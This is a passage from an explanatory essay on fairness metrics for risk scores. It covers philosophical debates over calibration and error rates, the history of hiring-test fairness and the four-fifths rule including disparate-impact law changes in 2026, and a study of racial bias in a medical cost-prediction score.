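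In the other case, a judge labels prisoners as high or low risk, using different cutoffs for men and women so that the error rates match. "High risk" then implies a different chance of reoffending for each sex, so the labels are not calibrated. Loi and Heitz count only the harm of keeping someone in prison who would not reoffend. Men and women who would not reoffend suffer this harm equally often, so Loi and Heitz see no discrimination.

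This second result is a weaker objection to calibration than it seems. The judge starts from a calibrated score and changes only the thresholds, and Hedden accepts that decision makers may sometimes use different thresholds for different groups. The result also depends on averaging the harm over non-reoffenders alone, as Loi and Heitz acknowledge. Averaged over everyone in each group, the harm can differ even when false positive rates are equal. The example test in the first section has a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, but it wrongly flags 10% of everyone in group 0 and 16% in group 1.

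Lippert-Rasmussen adds in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that when people make hiring decisions without an algorithm, we do not usually think a lack of calibration makes the process unfairly biased.

### Base rate tracking

Eva's own proposal, base rate tracking, requires average scores to differ between groups by as much as base rates do, because Eva thinks it unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. Hedden's coins pass this test, since the average score and the base rate are both 50% in each room.

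Eva supports the proposal with an example of car insurance in which calibration fails and the algorithm still seems fair. The four groups of drivers are equally large:

| Drivers | Accident rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

The score is not calibrated by age. Among drivers who score 5%, the young have more accidents, while among those who score 10%, the old do. These differences cancel out, so young and old drivers have the same average score and the same accident rate. Eva concludes that the algorithm favors neither age group.

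Hu doubts that many people would share this intuition. Credit history doesn't predict risk among young drivers, but those with bad credit receive twice the score of those with good credit. A young driver with bad credit therefore has a complaint regardless of the average for young drivers.

Another objection is that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, where everyone's bags are scanned even though some passengers are more likely to carry something forbidden. Singling out the riskier passengers would strike many people as less fair. Fleisher similarly describes a city that gives every house the maximum score for lead paint, so that all of them qualify to have it removed. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead in their homes, so the scores violate both calibration and base rate tracking, but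 no one has a reasonable complaint.

Eva could answthat these examples involve decisions, not predictions. An airport may know that its passengers pose different risks and still choose to scan everyone. The city's score works as an order to remove the paint and is little guide to the chance of finding any. The examples do show that a fair decision need not reflect base rates, but Eva's requirement applies to the estimates behind a decision.

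### Thieves

The philosopher David Gray Grant, who defends a version of equalized odds, uses an example with very different base rates. Professional thieves reoffend 90% of the time and amateurs 10% of the time. Group 1 has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and group 2 has the reverse. Suppose a court can tell them apart and detains the professionals:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, all detained | 100 | 10 |
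| Amateurs, all released | 10 | 100 |
| Would reoffend | 90 + 1 = 91 | 9 + 10 = 19 |
| Would not reoffend | 10 + 9 = 19 | 1 + 90 = 91 |
| False positive rate | 10/19 = 53% | 1/91 = 1% |
| False negative rate | 1/91 = 1% | 10/19 = 53% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 90% |

The false positives are the professionals who would not have reoffended. Group 1 has ten of them among the 19 people who would not have reoffended, and group 2 has one among 91. The false positive rates therefore differ by a factor of almost 50, even though the court treats all professionals alike and all amateurs alike.

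Equalizing the rates would produce absurd results. The court would have to release about 98 of group 1's 100 professionals to bring that group down to 1%. Alternatively, to bring group 2 up to 53%, it would have to detain about 52 of that group's amateurs while still releasing every amateur in group 1.

Grant concludes from this example that the usual version of equalized odds counts the wrong errors. In Grant's version, a procedure makes an error only when it misjudges what a person is like at the time of the decision. A professional thief who happens not to reoffend was still dangerous on the day of the hearing, so the court was right to judge the thief dangerous. The court therefore makes no errors in either group, and neither does Hedden's label reader, which correctly identifies every coin that favors heads.

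### Evidence that counts against a whole group

Under Grant's version, procedures that misjudge people in one group more often are still unfair, and Grant thinks this happens to disadvantaged groups because of the evidence available about them. Living in a poor neighborhood, for example, predicts both reoffending and failure to repay a loan. A poor person who is reliable will struggle to prove it, because their record looks the same as that of someone who is not. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness.

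To illustrate, suppose the court in the thieves example can't identify professionals and knows only whether a person has a steady job. No professional has one. Employers discriminate against group 1, so half of its amateurs are also out of work, compared with a tenth of the amateurs in group 2. Overall, 80% of jobless defendants reoffend, and the court detains every jobless defendant. It now detains half of the amateurs in group 1 and a tenth of those in group 2.

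By Northpointe's measure, predictive value, it is instead group 2 that is treated unfairly, because 86% of the people detained in group 1 would reoffend, compared with 50% in group 2. Yet an amateur thief from group 1 is five times as likely to go to jail by mistake, because of what employers did. Long's reply to Filbert is less convincing here, because the amateurs who lost out on jobs for belonging to group 1 have good reason to wish they had been in group 2.

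Grant's criterion is hard to apply, mainly because nobody can observe what a person was like at the hearing. An auditor sees only outcomes, which would give false positive rates of 53% and 1% in the original story and 76% and 11% in the version with jobs. Both gaps are large, although the court in the original story misjudges nobody. ProPublica's rates for COMPAS, 45% and 23%, could likewise come from misjudgment, from differences in risk between the groups, or from both. Grant accepts that we can't always know whether a procedure is fair in this sense. Applying the criterion would require independent evidence about the people being judged, such as how often employers turn away reliable applicants from each group.

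### Error ratios and equal care

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a different use of error rates. Predictive values help a judge decide what to believe about a defendant with a high score. But the judge must also act, which requires deciding how many dangerous people to release to avoid detaining one harmless person. Hellman argues that fairness requires the same tradeoff for every group, and that the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group gives some evidence of whether the same tradeoff was applied.

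Belief and action are less separate than this suggests. Bob's inaccurate film scores led him to the wrong actions, and a judge needs to know what a score means to apply Long's threshold. Still, a decision maker can hold accurate beliefs and care too little about some people's liberty, and predictive values alone would not show that.

In ProPublica's original data, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. In numbers of people, COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and three for every four among white defendants. By either measure, the errors favor detaining harmless Black defendants and releasing dangerous white ones.

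Hellman treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of unfairness, not as unfairness itself, because the ratio also depends on base rates. That dependence can be strong. In the thieves example, the court weighs the two mistakes identically, yet group 1 has ten false positives for each false negative and group 2 has the reverse. An auditor who knew only these ratios would suspect the court of extreme prejudice.

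Babic and Johnson King derive a similar test from the idea that a decision maker should care equally about every group. They too treat a difference in the ratio only as initial evidence of unequal care. This makes their view hard to refute with a single example, but it also means the ratio can't settle a dispute. How the developers chose the cutoff, and whether they knew how it would affect each group, would be more direct evidence of how much they cared.

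### When injustice produced the base rates

In the version of the thieves example with jobs, discrimination damages the evidence about people, but it can also change how they behave. Suppose group 1 has so many professional thieves because employers refused to hire its members. The base rates are then accurate and the court applies the same standard to both groups, but it jails group 1's members at a higher rate because of a wrong that others did to them.

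Hellman argues that anyone who deals with victims of injustice has a moral reason not to carry that injustice further. Other reasons can outweigh this one, such as the safety of the people a released thief would rob. Benjamin Eidelson, another legal scholar, focuses on the effects of inequality rather than its history. He argues that inequality along racial lines does harm, so banks and courts have reason not to entrench it. If a flood rather than discrimination had made one racial group poorer, Eidelson's reason would still apply to a bank that lends on the basis of wealth, but Hellman's would not.

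Neither argument favors a particular metric. The thieves' false positive rates are 53% and 1% whether the difference between the groups comes from discrimination or from free choice, so the gap cannot measure how much injustice caused it. An unjust history might justify a higher threshold for detention, or replacing detention with help finding work. How large a change is justified depends on the harm to defendants and to potential victims, which the error rates do not measure.

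An unjust history can also be a reason to break calibration. Fleisher imagines a college that scores Black applicants generously to redress past injustice, so a Black applicant with a score of 7 is less likely to graduate than a white applicant with the same score. Fleisher considers this fair but acknowledges that affirmative action is controversial.

Hedden would usually leave the prediction alone and address the injustice by other means. Hedden compares this to a charge for driving in a city at rush hour, which falls hardest on poor drivers. A government could exempt them, but a better policy would keep the charge and cut their income tax. Similarly, the government could keep an accurate risk score while reforming the justice system or changing the thresholds. Hedden admits that such measures are often politically impossible, in which case there can be good reason to change or abandon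 even a fair algorithm.

Lazar and Stone think the injustice can make the model itself unfair. In their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it for that group without making it unreasonably worse for others. Someone who knowingly uses such a model reinforces the injustice that made it inaccurate. This standard works well for Hedden's coins. The label reader makes twice as many mistakes in room B, but no one could improve on it, so the people in room B have no complaint.

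The standard fits the COMPAS dispute less well. In ProPublica's data, the program was wrong about 36% of Black defendants and 33% of white defendants when false positives and false negatives are counted together. That difference is much smaller than the one that caused the outcry. Lazar and Stone ask whether a better model was available, and answering that would require building alternatives and comparing them.

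### Comparing matched people

Fabian Beigang proposes comparing only people who are alike in every respect except their group. In the thieves example, this means matching professionals with professionals and amateurs with amateurs, which leaves ten of each in both groups. In each matched group, ten people would not reoffend and the court detains one of them, so both false positive rates are 10%. The predictive values are still 90%. Matching has made the base rates equal, so the conflict between error rates and predictive values disappears.

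The result depends on which trait is used to match people across the two groups. In the version with jobs, matching jobless people would suggest that the court is even-handed, since it detains all of them. Matching amateurs would show that it detains half of those in group 1 and a tenth of those in group 2. Auditors usually know who has a job but not who is a professional thief, so they would tend to make the first comparison, which hides the problem.

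Some critics reject the idea that an auditor can hold everything but race or sex constant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of an algorithm that favors programmers who studied mathematics. Society steers men toward mathematics and women away from it, so having studied it is arguably part of what it means to be a man in that society. Comparing only men and women with mathematics degrees would then remove part of what the auditor wants to examine. Beigang's method works best where people can agree on which differences are legitimate grounds for a decision, but most disputes about fairness are over which differences those are.

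### Where the arguments part ways

Some of these philosophers disagree because they judge different things. Hedden and Eva assess predictions, Long assesses decision procedures, and Hellman mainly assesses what people do. Grant describes a lender whose algorithm overestimates the risk of some Black applicants, all of whom are safe enough to get their loans anyway. These applicants have no complaint if fairness concerns only decisions, but they might have one if a false belief can wrong someone by itself.

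Hedden mentions a reason to take the second possibility seriously. In 1995 a woman at a Washington club mistook the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner there, for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat. Many people think her assumption was objectionable in itself, even if statistics about the club's staff and guests supported it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether invented groups can teach us anything about race. Hedden, Long and Eva look for principles that hold for any groups, including rooms and course sections. Lazar and Stone think that some reasons to care about a gap in error rates exist only because of what has happened to a particular group. These positions conflict less than they seem to. The coin example is a counterexample to the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, but they could still be unfair to Black defendants in the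 United States. Anyone who makes that narrower claim has to say which facts about those defendants, beyond the error rates, make the difference.

The remaining disagreement is about whether any metric defines fairness. Grant treats the revised equalized odds as a requirement of fairness, Beigang thinks that satisfying the matched criteria is enough to avoid unfair discrimination, and Hedden allows that calibration may be necessary. Fleisher argues that every metric is only evidence about fairness, and that its weight depends on what else we know about the case.

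The weight a gap in error rates deserves depends on how often a fair procedure would produce one. If a lottery had sorted thousands of people into Hedden's rooms, a fair algorithm would almost never have a ten-point gap in false positive rates, so finding one would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong. In Grant's example of the thieves, a fair court produces a 52-point gap every time. An auditor who knows the mix of professionals and amateurs in each group learns nothing from that gap, and should be more suspicious if it were missing.

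## Hiring tests: selection rates, the four-fifths rule and the qualified applicant pool

As in the thieves example, a gap in hiring rates is hard to interpret unless we know what kinds of people are in each group. In hiring, a positive is someone who could do the job well, and the base rate is the share of a group's applicants who could. Psychologists were arguing about how to handle differences in that share half a century before ProPublica reported on COMPAS.

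### The test-fairness debate of the 1960s and 1970s

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Critics soon asked whether the tests that employers and colleges used discriminated in this way. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts how researchers tried to answer this question.

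T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed predicting all students' college grades from their test scores with a single line. She considered the test biased against a group if its members consistently earned better grades than the line predicted, and biased in their favor if they consistently earned worse ones. Her standard is close to calibration. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three state-supported colleges and found little sign of bias. Later, larger studies found that Black students earned lower grades than their SAT scores predicted.

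A test can fail Cleary's criterion in this direction simply because base rates differ. Suppose true ability averages 60 points in one group and 50 in another, and half of the variation in scores within each group is luck. The best estimate of a person's ability is then halfway between their score and their group's average. For someone who scores 60, that is 60 in the first group and 55 in the second. A single line predicts something in between, so it overestimates the second group, even though luck affects everyone's score in the same way. Hutchinson and Mitchell mention another possible reason for the SAT result. The grades may be biased, perhaps more than the test.

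Robert Guion, who studied employment, wrote in 1966 that discrimination is unfair when people with equal chances of succeeding at a job have unequal chances of getting it. This is the single-threshold standard from the sections on policing and philosophy. Guion also saw that the standard is difficult to apply because nobody can observe a person's chance of succeeding, only whether they succeeded.

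In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed a kind of quota, in which the share of each group that an institution selects should be proportional to the share that would succeed. If 50% of one group and 20% of another would succeed, a college could admit 25% and 10%, or 50% and 20%, using different cutoffs if necessary. Thorndike accepted that this would always conflict with judging each individual by predicted performance.

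Richard Darlington showed how sharp the conflict was by writing the competing criteria as correlations. Let *g* be the correlation between group membership and performance, and *v* the correlation between test scores and performance. Each criterion then dictates how strongly group membership may correlate with test scores:

| Criterion | Required correlation | If *g* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
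| Cleary's | *g*/*v* | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | *g* | 0.2 |
| Scores unrelated to group among people who perform equally well | *g* × *v* | 0.1 |
| Scores unrelated to group | 0 | 0 |

The first three criteria agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups perform equally well. For normally distributed data, Cleary's criterion matches sufficiency from the impossibility section, and the last two match separation and independence, respectively. Oddly, a worse test needs a larger group difference to pass Cleary's criterion. If *v* were 0.25, the required correlation would be 0.8. Below 0.2, it would exceed 1, so no such test could pass.

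Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick found in 1976 that Thorndike's idea conflicts with itself. If it is fair to admit applicants in proportion to how many would succeed, it should be equally fair to reject them in proportion to how many would fail. Suppose 50% of applicants in one group and 20% in another would succeed. A college that admits 25% of the first group and 10% of the second admits half as many people as would succeed in each group. But out of every 100 applicants, it rejects 75 in the first group, or 1.5 for each one who would fail, and 90 in the second, or about 1.1 for each one who would fail. Because the base rates differ, the college can meet both standards only by admitting exactly 50% and 20%.

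Petersen and Novick also considered equal error rates and dismissed them, partly because they thought error rates could be equal only if base rates were too. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this is a mistake. The example test in the first section has equal error rates even though the base rates are 50% and 20%.

Research on such definitions nearly stopped after 1976. Several researchers had concluded that the choice between criteria depended on values and could not be made from statistics alone. Darlington suggested that institutions state openly how much weight they give to admitting members of a disadvantaged group, and Petersen and Novick wanted to include that weight in a calculation of expected benefit. The US Employment Service tried a cruder remedy in 1981, when it began ranking job seekers only against others in their own ethnic group. Congress banned this "race-norming" in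 the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

### Two hiring metrics that point in opposite directions

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 500 applicants in the first group and 200 in the second are qualified.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, hired | 425 | 140 |
| Qualified, rejected | 75 | 60 |
| Unqualified, hired | 125 | 120 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 375 | 680 |
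| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 15% | 30% |
| Share of unqualified applicants hired | 25% | 15% |
| Share of hires who are unqualified | 23% | 46% |
| Hires per qualified applicant | 1.1 | 1.3 |

An advocate for the second group could complain that its qualified applicants are twice as likely to be turned away as the first group's. A customer could complain that hires from the second group are twice as likely to be bad at the job, so the employer must be holding that group to a lower standard. Thorndike's measure, in the last row, supports the customer's complaint.

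Qualified applicants in the first group are 3.4 times as likely to be hired as unqualified ones (85% against 25%). In the second group they are 4.7 times as likely (70% against 15%), so a job offer is stronger evidence that an applicant is qualified. Despite this stricter selection, people hired from the second group are less likely to be qualified, because the group's base rate is lower. The odds that an applicant is qualified start at 1:1 in the first group and 1:4 in the second. An offer raises them to 3.4:1 (77%) in the first group and about 1.2:1 (54%) in the second.

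There are two arguments for relying on the rejection rates of qualified applicants rather than the share of bad hires. The share of bad hires depends on the base rate even when error rates are fixed, as the first section showed. The rejection rates also measure something applicants care about, which is whether being good at the job leads to getting it.

Hiring processes don't have fixed error rates, which is a problem for this argument. Employers mostly hire people who look likely enough to succeed, so infra-marginality affects their error rates too. Here are three ways to produce the same table of hires and rejections. Each percentage is the chance that an applicant is qualified, given everything in the application.

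| | First group, hired | First group, rejected | Second group, hired | Second group, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same standard | 550 at 77% | 450 at 17% | 260 at 54% | 740 at 8% |
| Harsher on the second group | 520 at 80%, 30 at 30% | 450 at 17% | 260 at 54% | 100 at 40%, 640 at 3% |
| Easier on the second group | 550 at 77% | 150 at 40%, 300 at 5% | 124 at 80%, 136 at 30% | 740 at 8% |

An employer who hires everyone with at least a 50% chance would produce the first row. In the second row, the employer rejects people from the second group with a 40% chance while hiring people from the first group with a 30% chance. In the third row, the groups are swapped. In all three rows, qualified members of the second group are twice as likely to be rejected as qualified members of the first. This puts them at a disadvantage, but neither that nor the higher share of bad hires proves a double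 standard. Gaebler and Goel's combined test, described in the section on policing, would also be inconclusive, because the group that gets hired more often also performs better.

Even the first row may hide statistical discrimination, if the employer rates identical applications differently because of the applicants' group averages. An audit study could detect this directly by sending employers matched applications. It would also avoid the selective labels problem, which here is that the employer never learns that 135 of the people it rejected were qualified.

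### The four-fifths rule

Regulators needed a measure they could use without knowing who was qualified. In the early 1970s, a committee advising California's Fair Employment Practice Commission chose 80% as the threshold for the ratio between groups' selection rates. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted it in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

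To apply the rule, one divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups. A result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer in the example hired 55% of the first group and 26% of the second, which gives a ratio of 0.47.

A perfect test would do worse, with a ratio of 0.40, because it would hire 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. To reach 0.8 without changing how it treats the first group, the employer would have to hire 440 people from the second, at least 240 of them unqualified. It could instead cut its hires from the first group to 325, but it would turn away at least 175 qualified people. The rule can't distinguish an employer with a good test from one whose test screens out capable members of the second group, because the calculation doesn't include ability.

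The calculation also doesn't account for the number of applicants. Suppose 10 people apply from each of two groups for eight jobs, and the employer picks names at random. Any split other than four and four gives a ratio of 0.6 or lower, and this happens 65% of the time, so a fair lottery would usually fail. But an employer that hires 50% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 42% of 10,000 from another passes with a ratio of 0.84, even though chance could not plausibly explain the difference of 800 jobs.

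The ratio of selection rates also depends on how selective the employer is. Hiring rates of 98% and 90% easily pass the four-fifths rule, even though the second group is rejected five times as often. Rates of 10% and 7% fail it, although the rejection rates, 90% and 93%, are almost the same.

The guidelines allow for some of this by telling agencies to consider statistical significance and small numbers, and to make an exception when a recruiting drive has brought in an unusual set of applicants. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim stress that the ratio is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, although software developers often treat it as one. They worry more about developers who build a model to meet the ratio, since that invites gaming, for example through the careless hiring described in the first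 section.

The ratio of selection rates is easier to defend as a reason to look more closely at a test. Applicants' qualifications are considered at the next step, when the employer has to show that the test is related to the job.

### Which pool to compare with

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that courts should compare the racial makeup of a school district's teachers with that of the qualified teachers in the relevant labor market, not with that of its pupils. The federal government had accused a district near St. Louis of a pattern of discrimination against Black teachers. The trial court had seen nothing suspicious, because the district had about the same small share of Black teachers as of Black pupils.

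That still left open which labor market was relevant. Over two school years the district had hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. The table shows how many it would be expected to hire if it drew at random from each pool:

| Pool | Black share | Expected Black hires | Actual hires compared with expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers in St. Louis County and the city | 15.4% | 62 | 6.5 standard deviations below |
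| Teachers in the county alone | 5.7% | 23 | 1.7 standard deviations below |

The Court regarded a shortfall of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. The district's shortfall is therefore suspicious if the hiring pool includes the city's teachers, but could be due to chance if it doesn't. The district argued for leaving the city out because the city's schools were trying to maintain a half-Black teaching staff and so drew Black teachers away from the suburbs. Justice Stevens, who dissented, noted that a third of the teachers the district hired had been living in the city. The Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide.

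The result for the employer in the earlier example also depends on the comparison pool. The second group makes up 50% of applicants, 32% of hires and 29% of qualified applicants. It looks badly underrepresented among hires when compared with all applicants, but slightly overrepresented when compared with qualified applicants. The second comparison is another form of Thorndike's criterion and has the same flaw. It uses only total hires, so the unqualified people the employer hired from the second group offset the qualified people it rejected.

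The Court thought that data on actual applicants would be very relevant, if anyone could produce them. But an employer's own behavior partly determines who applies. In the 1960s Hazelwood's recruiters had visited only predominantly white colleges, and had made no serious effort to recruit at either of Missouri's two predominantly Black ones. Hiring white and Black applicants at equal rates after that would not have undone the exclusion.

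The qualified pool is a useful reference point only if someone has checked that the qualification matters, because a definition of "qualified" can exclude people too. The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact, the doctrine behind the bail study's measure, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, required a high school diploma for its better jobs. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. If the company had hired half of the diploma holders in each group, selection rates within the "qualified" pool would have been equal, but Black men overall would have had about a third of white men's chance of a job. Employees without diplomas were already doing the work well.

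### Equal ability or measured ability

How far to trust a measured difference in qualifications depends partly on facts that people often don't have when they must decide. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), by Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, describes two assumptions people might make in that situation. The paper distinguishes the trait an employer cares about, such as ability, from what the employer can observe, such as test scores.

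Under the assumption called "what you see is what you get", measurements reflect the trait reasonably accurately. The counts of 500 and 200 qualified applicants are then roughly correct, and an employer that treats similar applicants similarly will hire more people from the first group. Under the assumption called "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the trait, so any difference in the measurements comes from bias in how society produces or records them. The employer should then aim for equal selection rates, even if that means treating people with the same test score differently.

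This explains why people can agree on every number in a hiring audit and still disagree about what it means. Hutchinson and Mitchell see a forerunner in 1970s work by John Hunter and Frank Schmidt that connected test-fairness criteria to ethical views such as individualism and proportional representation.

The second assumption can mean that groups have equal potential or that they have equal skills now. Groups born with equal potential may still differ in skill at 25 because one of them had worse schools. Someone with the talent to be an electrician can't safely wire a house without training. Equal potential is a strong argument for better schools and paid training, but justifying equal selection rates for skilled jobs today also requires showing that current skills are equal and the test mismeasures them. Employers can test that claim, for instance by hiring some applicants with lower scores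 and seeing how they perform. It's also possible that the groups differ in skill, but by less than the test scores suggest.

### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

In 1991, after *Griggs*, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and banned race-norming. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), a plaintiff must show that a particular selection procedure causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

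In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law and to review their pending cases and existing court settlements. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the disparate-impact theory. The Federal Trade Commission did the same in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

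The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, made the main legal argument in June 2026. It concluded that the EEOC's regulations on validation studies, the evidence employers use to show that a test is job-related, are unlawful. Under its opinion, plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works equally well and causes less disparity. According to the Justice Department's summary, employers need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, which is a much easier standard to meet than business necessity.

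The EEOC's published agenda scheduled a final rule for November 2026 that would withdraw its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes a proposal under White House review that appears to be this one. The EEOC says the change would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the EEOC also voted in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records.

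None of this repeals the statute. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, notes that private plaintiffs can still sue for disparate impact and states can enforce their own laws. Employers may therefore lose the official instructions for defending a test but still be liable if they can't defend it.

Supporters of the changes argue that the law should guarantee equal opportunity, not equal results. The executive order says that disparate-impact liability pushes employers into racial balancing and discourages them from using job-related tests. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that the EEOC's guidelines had fostered the discrimination they were meant to prevent. This argument has some force because an accurate and even-handed test will fail the four-fifths rule whenever base rates differ enough, and the easiest way to pass is to apply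 a different standard to each group.

Critics such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *Trump's Executive Order*, reply that the order is a fundamental misunderstanding of the law. The Leadership Conference also objects that agencies are being pushed to ask courts to lift orders that plaintiffs have already won. The statute lets employers defend a practice that the job requires, although the executive order describes a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. *Griggs* also supports the critics. Duke Power's diploma requirement kept out people who could do the work, and this was clear without proof of what the managers intended. A law limited to intent might have left the requirement in place.

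The two sides also disagree about whether employers should have to report workforce data. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the annual reports in which employers with at least 100 workers break down their workforce by job category, race and sex. EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) puts the cost to employers at about $273 million a year and says the reports have little practical use in enforcement. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, urges readers to defend the reports, arguing that discrimination is easier to deny when nobody measures it. The reports count employees, not applicants, so they can't provide selection rates or show who was qualified. They can provide the workforce figures for a comparison like the one in *Hazelwood*, but the labor market figures have to come from another source.

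New York City's Local Law 144 requires some employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum ratio. The law, which the city began enforcing in 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the tool every year and must post a summary online. The summary gives the audit date, the data source, and each category's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio. The impact ratios are calculated as in the four-fifths rule, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

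Job seekers and researchers can use these summaries to learn information that employers would otherwise keep private, and auditors can produce them without knowing who would have done the job well. But the lack of that knowledge also limits what anyone can conclude from them. The employer in the running example would publish hiring rates of 55% and 26% and a ratio of 0.47, which are consistent with all three explanations given earlier.

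For tools that produce scores, the auditor counts the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the cutoff the employer uses. If two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions half a standard deviation apart, the lower-scoring group's share above the median is 0.67 times the other group's. If a selective employer interviews only the top 5% of scorers, the ratio is 0.35.

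## Medical risk scores: mismeasured outcomes and groups with different patients

Doctors can often check a risk score against blood tests and diagnoses that its developers did not try to predict, whereas employers rarely find out whether the applicants they rejected would have done the job well. Such a check revealed a large racial disparity in a widely used American score that had looked fair by the outcome its developers chose. Medical data also show why a good model can perform worse for one group of patients even when every record is correct.

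### A score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use software that scores patients to decide whom to invite. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one commercial score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

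The researchers obtained records from a large academic hospital for 43,539 white patients and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. The software calculated a score from a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% for the program. It referred everyone else above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether the program would help them.

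The developers had trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Judged by cost, the score was close to calibrated, but it was far from calibrated for illness:

| Among patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
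| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Besides diagnoses, Obermeyer and colleagues compared blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anemia. At the same risk score, Black patients were in worse health than White patients on every measure. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar implied a 30% difference in death rates.

These measures also depend on access to care, because a patient who never sees a doctor has no test results. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9), so the records may understate how much sicker Black patients were.

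The score went wrong because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers to care, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

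Using cost to measure medical need made the two groups' base rates look similar. Black patients averaged 58% more chronic conditions than white patients (1.9 against 1.2) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540).

Predicting cost was a reasonable choice for some purposes. One aim of the programs was to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. An insurer setting a budget could have used this score for both Black and white patients. But hospitals were using it to find the sickest patients, and it was biased for that purpose. COMPAS similarly predicts arrests when courts care about crime, but in this case the hospital's own records contained a better measure of how sick patients were.

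### What a different label changed

According to the study's abstract, removing the disparity would raise "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5%". These figures are the share of automatically identified patients who were Black, not the share of Black patients whom the hospital identified.

To get the higher figure, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next patients to be swapped were equally sick. They measured sickness by the number of chronic conditions patients turned out to have that year, which a hospital could not have known when it calculated the scores.

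A more practical estimate comes from three models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained on the hospital's data without using race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The patients selected using chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those selected using cost, which matters if the aim is to find expensive patients.

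Doctors could have corrected the score but mostly didn't. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random at each score level would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the study's test. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level would have made it 26.9%.

These results describe the product in the mid-2010s. The study did not name it, and eight of the top US health insurers declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to test a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health. In the manufacturer's national data, the combined label reduced Black patients' excess of chronic conditions at a given score by 84%.

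### A biased score with no gap on any metric

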